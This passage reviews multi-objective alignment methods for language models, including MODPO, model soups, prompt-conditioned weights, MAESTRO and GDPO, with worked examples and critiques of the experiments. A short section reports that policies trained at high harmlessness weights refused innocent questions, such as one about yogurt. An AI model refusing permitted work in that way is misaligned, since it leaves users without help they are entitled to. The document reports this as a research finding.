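The safety experiment used 10,000 examples from BeaverTails. The prompts are meant to provoke unsafe answers, and each pair of responses has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues started from a reproduction of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, and trained small add-on matrices at six objective weights from 0 to 1. In a controlled version, two public reward models replaced the human labels and scored the results. In another version, the researchers used the human labels and had GPT-3.5 judge helpfulness and GPT-4 judge harmlessness.

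In the controlled version, MODPO's front was at least as good as MORLHF's. MODPO generally did better on helpfulness and MORLHF slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because refusing is a safe strategy that is easy to find with reinforcement learning. MODPO had a larger advantage at $\beta=0.5$ than at 0.1, but its policies also moved somewhat further from the reference model. With human labels, MODPO's front was better than MORLHF's.

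MODPO also beat loss weighting and DPO soups, which average the weights of separately trained models, at both values of $\beta$. Zhou and colleagues suggest that loss weighting does worse because it learns two sets of noisy labels at once. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) identifies a related weakness in mixtures of separate datasets, where each pair carries information about only one objective. MODPO's subtracted term adds information about the second objective to every pair. Loss weighting also has a different target, which could explain part of the gap.

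Another baseline was best-of-$n$, which samples $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest weighted reward. At $\beta=0.5$, Zhou and colleagues chose $n=64$ to roughly match MODPO's KL divergence. At $\beta=0.1$, matching it would have required an impractically large $n$, so they capped $n$ at 128. They conclude that MODPO matches or outperforms existing methods overall. Best-of-$n$ also has the disadvantage of having to generate $n$ responses to every prompt.

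When a user asked for the Secretary of State's home address, the safety model with all the weight on helpfulness gave what it presented as a home address. The model with a helpfulness weight of 0.4 gave an office address, and the one with 0.1 refused. Intermediate weights did not always give a sensible compromise. When asked how to sell drugs, the 0.4 model first declined, then suggested researching the local market and ways to reach customers.

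Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on long answers using QA-Feedback, a set of questions with Wikipedia passages. The dataset includes overall preference pairs and annotators' marks for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, wrong or unverifiable text, and missing information. Public reward models turn these marks into scores for relevance, factuality and completeness. The researchers combined overall preference with one score at a time, at four weights. MODPO outperformed MORLHF on all three combinations, with the smallest advantage on completeness. The relevance and factuality models award only +1 or −1 for each part of a sentence, which may have made the gradients noisier for MORLHF.

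These results are weaker evidence of answer quality than the safety results, because the same reward models that guided training also scored the answers. When factuality or completeness had most of the weight, some models copied passages from the source, which avoids errors and omissions without answering the question well. Best-of-12 scored far above both methods on this task, but it selected its answers with the same models that scored them, so Zhou and colleagues left it out of the main comparison. They plotted only checkpoints that lay on a front, and people did not judge the final outputs in either task.

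### How Zhou and colleagues measured the computing saving

The claimed threefold saving refers to GPU hours for training one language model. In the safety task, MODPO took 4.0 hours and MORLHF took 13.8, about 3.5 times as many. For long answers, MODPO took 9.4 hours and MORLHF took 34.0, about 3.6 times as many.

Zhou and colleagues leave out the training time for the extra reward models because a developer can train each one once and reuse it for every weighting. This is reasonable when training models for a whole front of weightings. If the initial DPO run takes about as long as a MODPO run, the six safety models need about 24 hours in total, compared with 83 for six MORLHF models. A developer who wants only one weighting would need two runs, or about 8 hours, so MODPO would be less than twice as fast as MORLHF, before counting the time to train MORLHF's own reward models.

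Each new choice of weights requires another training run. Zhou and colleagues extended the long-answer task to three objectives and varied the weights in steps of one third, which gives ten combinations. Steps of one tenth would give 66. MODPO also produced the better front with three objectives.

### Later tests by other researchers

*Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) repeated the safety set-up with 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from the same family as BeaverTails. As the weight on helpfulness rose, the average helpfulness score rose and harmlessness got worse. This reproduces the trade-off, though with one random seed and no comparison with reinforcement learning. Neither using the model trained at the nearest weight nor merging two neighbouring models reliably matched a model trained at the desired weight.

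They also trained MODPO on seven pairs of objectives from HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. Helpfulness supplied the labels, and a reward model supplied the second objective. Before training, they measured how often the labels for the two objectives conflicted. Then they checked at which weights the policy improved on both:

| Second objective | Conflicting pairs | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|
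| HelpSteer: correctness | 2.7% | all |
| HelpSteer: coherence | 6.7% | all |
| HelpSteer: complexity | 20.2% | two of five |
| HelpSteer: more verbosity | 22.6% | only 0.9 |
| HelpSteer: less verbosity | 77.4% | none |
| UltraFeedback: instruction following | 16.4% | none |
| UltraFeedback: honesty | 18.1% | none |
| UltraFeedback: truthfulness | 19.2% | none |

The HelpSteer results fit the conflict rates. Helpfulness and correctness almost always agree there, so one policy can serve both and choosing weights adds little. On UltraFeedback, MODPO scored poorly at every weight, but the trained models also produced very long, repetitive answers, averaging up to about 970 words. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated new answers from the same models with a limit on repetition, average length fell by more than half and both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15, while the HelpSteer scores hardly changed. The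 limit also altered the wording and content of the answers, so this test cannot show whether the reward model had simply penalised repetition. Still, the improvement shows that poor scores at every weight need not mean that the objectives conflict.

Shen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, compared MODPO with other direct methods on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using UltraFeedback and equal weights. Reward models scored the answers, and the figures are averages over three runs:

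| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.580 | 0.304 | 0.189 |
| DPO on pooled pairs | 0.604 | 0.306 | 0.201 |
| DPO soup | 0.613 | 0.322 | 0.215 |
| MODPO | 0.618 | 0.348 | 0.233 |
| Shen and colleagues' method | 0.639 | 0.369 | 0.248 |

MODPO did better than pooling and averaging on all three measures, though its lead on helpfulness was small. Keeping the signals separate should matter most when they conflict, and the difference was much larger on a subset where the helpfulness and honesty preferences disagreed. On that subset, pooled DPO fell to 0.340 for helpfulness and 0.073 for honesty, while MODPO scored 0.613 and 0.339.

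MODPO did not have an advantage in every test. On mathematics, its accuracy was within a third of a percentage point of pooled DPO's, and its explanations scored 2 points higher for engagement. In simulated tutoring, the two had the same accuracy, but MODPO scored 36.0% for engagement against 44.6% for pooled DPO. The researchers were testing a rival method of their own, so they may have put less effort into tuning MODPO.

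### What a weighted sum can miss

Zhou and colleagues list linear scalarisation as a limitation, because people's preferences may not combine by simple addition. The sleeping-tablet example shows one consequence. Suppose there is another response, D, which gives the maximum dose printed on the packet and says to check with a pharmacist:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A: gives a dose | 3 | 1 |
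| B: refers to a pharmacist | 1 | 4 |
| D: gives the packet limit and refers | 2 | 2 |

D is safer than A and more helpful than B, so neither is better than D on both objectives. D's weighted score is 2 whatever the weights, but at least one of A and B always scores 2.2 or more, so no weighting ranks D first. In optimisation theory, a trade-off is called supported if it maximises some weighted sum. Lee and colleagues note that when all the weights are positive, the maximum is a supported point on the Pareto front. A weight of zero gives a weaker guarantee, since the policy could still improve on the ignored objective without getting worse on the other.

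A language model is a randomised policy, so it can mix answers. A policy that answers A half the time and B half the time averages 2 for helpfulness and 2.5 for safety, which is better than always answering D. Any mixture of two policies is also a policy, so the possible average rewards form a convex set. Therefore, if the policy is unrestricted, every point on their Pareto front maximises some weighted sum.

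Finding those points by changing the weights is still difficult without a KL penalty. At a helpfulness weight of 0.6, A, B and every mixture of them tie. Just below 0.6 the best policy always answers B, and just above it always answers A. The KL penalty makes the best policy unique and its probabilities change smoothly. If the reference model gives each response a probability of one third, the best policies are:

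| Weight on helpfulness | A, B and D at $\beta=0.5$ | A, B and D at $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21%, 58%, 21% | 1%, 99%, 1% |
| 0.6 | 37%, 37%, 25% | 47%, 47%, 6% |
| 0.7 | 55%, 20%, 25% | 98%, 1%, 2% |

With the weaker penalty, almost all of the change happens between weights of 0.5 and 0.7, so evenly spaced weights can leave a large part of the front unexplored. In this example, no weighting at any $\beta$ raises the probability of D above one third, its value in the reference model.

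That is a problem if the quality of each answer matters, because cautious answers given to other people don't protect a father whose son receives A. A reward equal to the lower of the two scores would favour D, which would get 2, while A and B would each get 1. The usual MODPO derivation can't use this reward, because it subtracts the other objectives from a sum to isolate the labelled one. The version with random labels accepts any reward, so it could in principle use the lower score, but Zhou and colleagues tested it only with weighted sums.

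*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) maximises one objective while keeping the others above chosen thresholds. This lets a developer specify a level of safety instead of searching for the weight that produces it. However, a threshold on average safety would still permit a policy that mixes safer and less safe answers. In the example, the most helpful policy that reaches an average safety of 2 answers A two thirds of the time and B the rest.

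A weighted sum also always ranks two responses or declares a tie. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, argue that a labeller who declines to choose between conflicting qualities may be giving useful information. They extend the Bradley-Terry model so that labellers can also call two options equivalent or incomparable. The extended model learns a separate reward for each objective, but its loss is no longer convex, so the best fit is harder to find.

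The set of average rewards that unrestricted policies can reach is convex, but the set that a single real network can reach may not be. Some trade-offs on the network's Pareto front may then not maximise any weighted sum of the rewards. Choosing at random between two trained models would give average rewards between theirs, but would require storing both models.

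## One model for many weightings

MODPO needs a new training run for every set of weights, and researchers have tried several ways to avoid this. AMoPO trains one model, and its training procedure sets the weights. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) trains one model per objective and averages the models' parameters afterwards. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) presents MO-ODPO, which puts the weights in the prompt. MAESTRO, by Lee and colleagues, also puts the weights in the prompt, and it chooses which weights to train on.

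| Method | Other models needed during training | When someone can change the weights |
|---|---|---|
| AMoPO | none | only before training |
| Rewarded soups | a reward model for each objective, a reference model and a value model | after training, by merging again |
| DPO soups | a reference model | after training, by merging again |
| MO-ODPO | a reward model for each objective and a reference model | with every prompt |
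| MAESTRO | a reward model for each objective, a reference model and small value networks | with every prompt |

### AMoPO: weights from token probabilities

AMoPO makes one copy of each prompt per dimension and adds a tag with the dimension's name and a score. In the main experiments, the dimensions were helpfulness, correctness and instruction following. HelpSteer2 already has human ratings for the first two, and GPT-4o supplied the third. If $x_k$ is the prompt tagged with dimension $k$, and $P$ is again the geometric mean of the token probabilities, the loss for one pair is

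$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AMoPO}}=-\sum_k \alpha_k\log\sigma\big(\beta\log P(y_w\mid x_k)-\beta\log P(y_l\mid x_k)\big)$$

Each term is SimPO's loss without the target margin. The loss uses only the current policy's probabilities, so it needs neither a reward model nor a reference model.

To set the weights $\alpha_k$, the procedure calculates the mean and variance of the probabilities that the policy gives to the responses' tokens under each tagged prompt. It then draws one number per dimension from a Gaussian distribution with that mean and variance, and applies a softmax to these numbers so that the weights are positive and add up to 1.

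Suppose the mean token probabilities under the three tags are 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58. Without randomness, the weights would be 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. But token probabilities vary widely within a response. With a standard deviation of 0.35, the draws could easily be 0.97, 0.60 and 0.23, which give weights of 0.46, 0.32 and 0.22. The means are probably close together, because the responses are the same and the prompts differ only in their tags. Most of the variation in the weights would then be due to chance.

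*AMoPO* describes the mechanism as adaptive because it favours dimensions in which the model is more confident. If a developer cares most about correctness, the mechanism doesn't take that into account, and the dimensions it favours may be the ones that need training least. The developer can use fixed weights instead of sampled ones, but changing them later requires retraining, and users can't set them.

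Conflicting labels are also a problem. Suppose response A is more helpful, response B is more correct, and the dataset marks A as chosen. To represent the conflict, the loss should favour A under the helpfulness tag and B under the correctness tag. As written, the algorithm loops over the dimensions and changes only the prompt, so A remains the chosen response for every dimension. The derivation in the appendix also keeps this order. The score in the tag might teach the model to associate A with low correctness, but the loss would still make A more likely relative to B. Data preparation may have included relabelling the pairs, but the paper doesn't mention it.

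*AMoPO* reports that the margins for all three dimensions rose together during training, and presents this as evidence of improvement in each. But if the labels were identical and the prompts nearly identical, the margins would probably rise together anyway.

The main tests used Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o, which had also rated instruction following in the training data, judged the answers:

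| Method | AlpacaEval 2, 7B | ArenaHard, 7B | AMoPO's average gain over it, 7B | AMoPO's average gain over it, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 45.2% | 52.2% | | |
| ORPO | 13.1% | 27.4% | 163.5% | 122.0% |
| DPO | 41.5% | 56.4% | 18.6% | 8.6% |
| MODPO | 52.8% | 63.4% | 4.4% | 8.2% |
| SimPO | 56.1% | 64.2% | 2.1% | 6.1% |
| AMoPO | 58.5% | 64.4% | | |

The gains are relative improvements averaged over these two benchmarks and MT-Bench. The paper's headline figure is a 28.5% improvement over existing methods, which matches the average gain over seven baselines at both model sizes. Without ORPO, that average falls to about 9.5%. ORPO scored far below the untrained model, probably because the run went wrong or because its SFT term taught the model to imitate answers worse than its own. SimPO is the most informative baseline because its loss is so similar to AMoPO's,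 and AMoPO's lead over it was small at 7 billion parameters.

Replacing equal weights with sampled ones raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 57.6% to 58.5% but lowered its ArenaHard score from 65.2% to 64.4%. The gains were larger with the 32-billion-parameter version, at about 4 points on each benchmark, and with Llama 3.1 8B, whose ArenaHard score rose from 43.6% to 56.2%. Showing that confidence caused these gains would also require testing random weights that ignore the model's probabilities.

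In a human evaluation of 60 answers from the 14-billion-parameter models, AMoPO scored 3.49 for helpfulness and 3.22 for correctness, compared with 3.41 and 3.20 for MODPO. In a test on AlpacaEval 2 prompts, AMoPO led MODPO on harmlessness by 4 percentage points with the smaller model and 1 point with the larger. None of these tests varied the weights to trace a Pareto front, so they don't show whether AMoPO can serve people with different priorities.

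### Averaging the parameters of specialised models

Rewarded soups leave the choice of weights until after training. The developer trains one expert per objective, starting each from the same model. With $\theta_i$ for the parameters of expert $i$, the merged model has parameters

$$\theta=\sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\lambda_i=1$$

Each choice of $\lambda$ gives another model without further training. The developer can try several on a validation set and keep the best.

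A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so it isn't obvious that merging experts by averaging their parameters should work. Suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, and its helpfulness is $1-\theta^2$ and its harmlessness is $1-(1-\theta)^2$. The helpfulness expert ends training at $\theta=0$ and the harmlessness expert at $\theta=1$. Each scores 1 on its own objective and 0 on the other. The merged model at $\theta=0.5$ scores 0.75 on both, whereas choosing an expert at random for each prompt would average only 0.5 on each. In this example, merging also gives the best trade-off for any weighting. If helpfulness has weight $w$ and harmlessness has weight $1-w$, the weighted score is highest at $\theta=1-w$, which is the parameter of a soup with those weights.

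Rame and colleagues split the idea into two hypotheses. The first, which they call linear mode connectivity, is that a merged model scores at least as well on every reward as the weighted average of the experts' scores. The second, which is stronger, is that the merged models make up the Pareto front. They prove that both hold approximately when the rewards are quadratic functions of the parameters and their curvatures satisfy certain conditions.

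The second hypothesis can fail when the first holds. Suppose there are two parameters, $a$ and $b$. Helpfulness is $1-a^2-4b^2$, so it depends mainly on $b$, and harmlessness is $1-4(1-a)^2-(1-b)^2$, so it depends mainly on $a$:

| Model | $a$ | $b$ | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness expert | 0 | 0 | 1 | −4 |
| Harmlessness expert | 1 | 1 | −4 | 1 |
| Equal soup | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
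| Trained on the average reward | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The soup does much better than the −1.5 from choosing an expert at random, but a model trained on the average reward does better than the soup on both objectives. The best compromise keeps $a$ close to the harmlessness expert's value and $b$ close to the helpfulness expert's. A soup can't do this because it mixes every parameter in the same proportion.

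Even the first hypothesis depends on a shared starting point. For example, suppose a network has two hidden units that each multiply the input by a weight and replace negative results with zero, and the network adds their outputs. With weights of 1 and −1, the network outputs the absolute value of the input, and swapping the weights gives the same output. Averaging these two networks gives weights of 0 and 0, so the merged network always outputs zero. Networks trained from different random starts can differ in this way even when they compute the same function. Starting from one pretrained model tends to keep the experts' parameters close enough for averaging to work.

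In their language experiments, Rame and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B with PPO on summarisation, question answering, film reviews and general assistance. They compared soups with models trained on weighted rewards by measuring the area between each front and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. On news summaries the soup's area was 0.367, against 0.340 for separate training, and on Reddit posts it was 1.176, against 1.186. The soups came close to separate training with only two training runs. But for several of the tasks, including general assistance, all the reward models scored answers for adequacy and differed mainly in architecture and training, so those tests provide little evidence about objectives that conflict.

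### DPO soups and conflicting experts

A DPO soup uses the same merging step but trains each expert with DPO on its own preference pairs, so it needs no reward models. For example, *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) merges a model trained for empathy with one trained for safety. MODPO divides by the weight of the labelled objective, and *COS-DPO* (2024) found this kind of training unstable when a weight was close to zero. DPO soups avoid this problem because a weight of zero leaves that expert out of the merge.

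The way the experts are trained can make merging harder. *OrthAlign* (2025) describes a finding that models trained through small add-on matrices are less well aligned with one another than fully trained ones. The KnOTS method therefore transforms each model's changes into a common space before merging them. Many of the multi-objective experiments described so far used such matrices, so weak results from soups may be partly due to how the experts were trained.

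Conflicting preference pairs are another problem. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VC-Soup*, try to remove them before training the experts. They score both responses with a reward model for each objective, put the scores on a common scale and calculate the chosen response's lead on each. With leads of $g_1,\ldots,g_n$, the consistency of a pair is

$$\mathrm{VC}=\frac{\sum_i g_i}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}}$$

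A response that leads by 2 on one objective and 1 on another has a consistency of 0.95, while one that leads by 2 and trails by 1 has a consistency of 0.32. With two objectives, a threshold of 0.71 keeps only pairs in which the chosen response is at least as good on both. A threshold of 0 also keeps pairs in which the objectives conflict, as long as the chosen response's total lead is positive.

Xu and colleagues report that soups trained on the filtered pairs consistently beat existing methods. However, the filter needs reward models, which DPO had made unnecessary. It also removes the pairs that show how to resolve a conflict. Experts trained only on responses that are better on all objectives should be easier to merge, but they may differ less, which would leave less to adjust. Li and colleagues had already found that removing conflicting pairs narrowed the range of available trade-offs.

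Developers can also leave the experts' parameters alone and mix their predictions. If each expert has reached the optimum of the KL-penalised objective for its own reward, with the same $\beta$ and reference model, the best policy for a weighted reward is

$$\pi_w(y\mid x)\propto \pi_1(y\mid x)^{w}\,\pi_2(y\mid x)^{1-w}$$

This is exact for whole responses. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) proposes mixing the experts' predictions at each token, which is only an approximation. The models must share a vocabulary, but their parameters don't need to average well. Every expert has to run for every token, so using two objectives roughly doubles the computation needed to answer.

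A merged model takes no more compute or memory to run than one of the experts it combines. That advantage shrinks if every user wants a different weighting, because the system must then merge the experts again for each request or store many merged copies.

### Putting the weights in the prompt

MO-ODPO trains one model to read the weights as part of its instructions, so changing them requires only new text. Each training step works as follows:

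1. Draw a set of weights and round each to one decimal place.
2. Add the weights to the start of a prompt, for example 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness.
3. Sample two responses from the current policy.
4. Score both with a reward model for each objective, without showing those models the weights.
5. Add up the weighted scores, label the higher-scoring response as chosen and apply the DPO loss.

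In the sleeping-tablet example, the response with the dose wins at a helpfulness weight of 0.8, and the referral to a pharmacist wins at 0.4. The policy can satisfy both of these conflicting labels because they belong to different prompts. AMoPO's tagged prompts would also make this possible if the labels changed with the tag.

As with merged ratings, the loss uses only the order of the weighted scores, so the method does not target exactly the same policy as reinforcement learning on the weighted reward. The rewards also need similar scales, or the one that varies most will determine most labels. Gupta and colleagues rescaled each reward to roughly the range from 0 to 1.

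They tested the method with two small versions of Google's PaLM 2. One task was to balance helpfulness and harmlessness on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. The other was to summarise Reddit posts, with one reward for overall quality and another for factual consistency. They gave the methods similar amounts of training, with two epochs for MO-ODPO and one for each of the two experts in a soup. They measured every front at 11 weightings.

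MO-ODPO had a better front than rewarded soups, Rewards-in-Context (supervised training on prompts with target reward values), and a prompt-conditioned version of reinforcement learning. Soups trained with online DPO had a wider front than MO-ODPO and the highest score on each individual objective, but MO-ODPO offered better compromises in between. The abstract's claim that MO-ODPO dominates existing baselines is therefore too strong if it includes these soups.

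The researchers also had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare 1,000 answers, since a policy can exploit the reward models used to train it. MO-ODPO's win rates were 3% to 15% higher than the other methods', and its smallest lead was over prompt-conditioned reinforcement learning. When a user asked how to get a bank job with a fake identity, MO-ODPO at a helpfulness weight of 0.8 advised against it and listed the risks, while the reinforcement-learning model recommended a fake résumé. At a weight of 0.2, both refused. The weights influence the model's answers but, as Gupta and colleagues note, don't guarantee any particular balance.

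### Which weights to train on

The results of prompt conditioning depend on how often each weighting appears in training. Gupta and colleagues draw the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over numbers that add up to 1. If every objective has the same concentration $c$, then $c=1$ makes all weightings equally likely. Values below 1 favour extreme weightings, and values above 1 favour nearly equal weights.

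On HH-RLHF, a low concentration produced a model that could be either helpful or harmless but could not balance the two, and a high concentration worked better. On summaries, a high concentration made the model give similar responses at every weighting. The best settings were 1.0 for HH-RLHF and 0.7 for summaries. The researchers could find them only by training several models, which partly defeats the purpose of a method meant to save training runs.

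Lee and colleagues adjust the distribution during training instead. Their starting point is that a good average can hide poor service at a few weightings. Suppose a policy scores 0.9 at 90% of weightings and 0.3 at the rest, while another scores 0.8 and 0.4. The first has the better average, 0.84 against 0.76, but the second does better where service is worst. MAESTRO therefore uses the objective

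$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\mathrm{Dir}(c)}\left[\sum_i w_i R_i(\pi,w)\right]$$

Here $R_i(\pi,w)$ is the average reward on objective $i$ when the prompt contains the weights $w$, and $c$ now has a separate value for each objective. Training adjusts the policy to raise the weighted reward and adjusts $c$, the adversary, to lower it. The adversary is therefore a short list of numbers, not another network.

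Each round starts with eight prompts with weights drawn from the current distribution. The policy answers them and the reward models score the answers. To keep an objective with large numbers from dominating, the algorithm replaces each score with a smoothed rank within the batch. It then estimates $g_i$, the effect of raising $c_i$ on the average weighted rank, and updates

$$c_i\leftarrow c_i\,e^{-\eta g_i}$$

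With the usual $\eta$ of 0.1, a $g_i$ of 1 lowers $c_i$ by about 10%. The algorithm also keeps every $c_i$ between 0.001 and 100. The policy then answers another 64 prompts using weights drawn from the new distribution, and PPO updates the policy with the weighted rewards.

One drawback of the objective is that it favors weightings where the reward is low, even if the policy has no room to improve there. In the sleeping-tablet example, the best possible weighted score is 3 when only helpfulness counts and 4 when only safety counts, but 2.2 at a helpfulness weight of 0.6. Even a perfect policy would score lowest at that weight, so the adversary could keep choosing weightings near 0.6 after the policy had nothing left to learn from them. Using ranks doesn't solve this, because they don't measure how far the policy is from the best achievable result either.

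The experiments used Llama 2 7B and small add-on matrices. The comparison included Bone Soups, which merge experts trained on unequal mixtures of rewards, and Panacea, which builds the weights into the add-on matrices. In the table, the front's size is the area it covers, so larger is better here, and the worst score is the lowest weighted reward at any tested weighting:

| Method | BeaverTails: size of front | BeaverTails: worst score | Summaries: size of front | Summaries: worst score |
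|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 0.29 | 0.92 | −0.27 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 0.41 | 1.47 | −0.18 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.02 | 1.32 | −0.24 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.32 | 0.79 | −0.62 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.76 | 1.48 | −0.28 |

All figures are averages over five seeds, and the BeaverTails figures are for harmlessness and helpfulness. MAESTRO had a clear advantage on BeaverTails. On summaries, its front was no larger than Bone Soups', within the margin of error, and its worst score ranked only fourth of five, although the method is designed to improve the worst case.

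MAESTRO took 9 GPU hours on BeaverTails, compared with 19 for rewarded soups and 102 for separate reinforcement-learning runs at 11 weightings. The differences come mostly from the number of runs, since each run took about 9 hours.

Lee and colleagues trained the same model with three fixed distributions to isolate the effect of the adversary. A concentration of 5 was the best of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness. The adversary outperformed the fixed distributions modestly on the first pair and by much more on the second. These results support choosing the distribution during training, at least when the developer doesn't know which weightings will be difficult.

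They could not get MO-ODPO to work in their experiments. Although they rescaled the rewards and searched over the main settings, its front was still bunched together after four epochs. They suggest that Gupta and colleagues' fully trained PaLM 2 models were easier to steer from the start, and do not treat the failure as evidence against the method. Prompt conditioning may therefore depend on how well the original model follows such prompts.

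MAESTRO stayed ahead when other reward models scored its answers, but this test also exposed a flaw in the training reward for HH-RLHF. At high harmlessness weights, the policies refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model gave these refusals high scores, an error that choosing the weights well does not correct, while the one used in the test gave them low scores.

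There is also little to gain when the objectives hardly conflict. The helpfulness and harmlessness reward models often conflicted on HH-RLHF, ranking pairs of responses the same way only 26% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. For summary quality and faithfulness, agreement was about 44%. With a different reward model for quality, MAESTRO gave almost identical summaries at every weighting, and even separately trained models differed only slightly.

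## Several rewards inside reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses scores, so a developer can reward correct answers, valid formatting and brevity without turning any of them into preference pairs. Updating the policy still requires a single number for each response, so the result depends on how the developer combines the scores.

### Scoring a group of responses

Many recent pipelines use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and others introduced in 2024. GRPO drops PPO's value model and instead compares responses to the same prompt. The policy samples a group of responses, each response receives a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm standardises the rewards within the group:

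$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Training then makes responses with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely, and it limits the size of each change as PPO does. The KL penalty goes directly into the objective rather than into the reward (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026, *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*).

Suppose the policy writes four answers to an arithmetic problem and only the first is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the right answer gets an advantage of 1.5 and each wrong one gets −0.5. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Such prompts can make up most of a dataset. In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) sampled four responses to each of 598 candidate prompts for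 a safety experiment and kept only the 130 where some responses were harmful and others were not.

With several rewards, developers usually add them up and standardise the total.

### When two successes count as one

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) identifies a fault in this procedure. Suppose two responses are scored with two yes-or-no rewards, one for a correct answer and one for the right format. If the first response meets neither criterion and the second meets one, the totals are 0 and 1, and the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second response meets both, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are the same because the standard deviation doubles along with the difference. Meeting two criteria therefore gives a response no greater advantage than meeting one. In a group of two, GRPO keeps only the information about which response was better, as a preference pair does.

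Liu and colleagues call this reward collapse. Their remedy, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), is not a variant of DPO despite its name. It standardises each reward within the group first and then adds the results:

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

When the second response meets one criterion, the other reward is the same for both responses and adds nothing, so the advantage is 0.71. When it meets both, each reward adds 0.71, for a total of 1.41. GDPO then standardises these sums over the whole batch, so that using more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Without this step, training sometimes failed to converge.

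Larger groups preserve more of the difference. With totals of 0, 0, 1 and 2, GRPO gives advantages of −0.78, −0.78, 0.26 and 1.31, so the response that meets both criteria is still ahead. But GRPO still distorts comparisons between prompts. With totals of 0, 0, 0 and 1, the best response meets only one criterion but gets an advantage of 1.5, more than the 1.31 for meeting both in the other group.

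Liu and colleagues count the distinct sets of advantages each method can produce. GDPO can produce the most, and its lead grows with the number of responses and rewards. But more distinct advantages aren't necessarily more accurate, and one of their examples is wrong. In it, two responses meet only the first of two criteria, and a third response meets only the second. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero, and Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would not. But the standardised rewards are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first criterion and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the second, so with equal weights they sum to zero for each response under GDPO too.

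A simpler remedy would be to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The second response would then get 0.5 for meeting one criterion and 1 for meeting both.

### Tool calls, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues tested all three versions on tool calling, in which a model has to choose external functions and fill in their arguments. They trained two Qwen 2.5 Instruct models on 4,000 examples, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. These are averages over five runs, measured on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard:

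| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | none | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B | GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B | none | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

With the simpler remedy, the model never learned the required format. GDPO was more accurate than GRPO at both sizes, by 2.6 and 1.7 points.

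In the mathematics experiments, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. The models trained for 500 steps on competition problems, with 16 responses per problem. On AIME, a difficult competition, the results were as follows, with the share of responses over the length limit in brackets:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
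| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

Both methods made the answers much shorter but somewhat less accurate on AIME, where accuracy fell less with GDPO than with GRPO. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO consistently outperformed GRPO. That is true of length, where GDPO did better in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but its accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and equal in one.

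The training curves for the 1.5-billion-parameter model show a conflict between the two rewards. Under both methods, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while the correctness reward fell. The correctness reward then recovered and kept improving under GDPO. Under GRPO it recovered less, and after about 400 steps it began to decline while the longest responses grew sharply. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to inaccurate advantages. They may be right, but GDPO also rescales over the batch, which they found to improve stability, so the curves don't isolate the effect of reward collapse.

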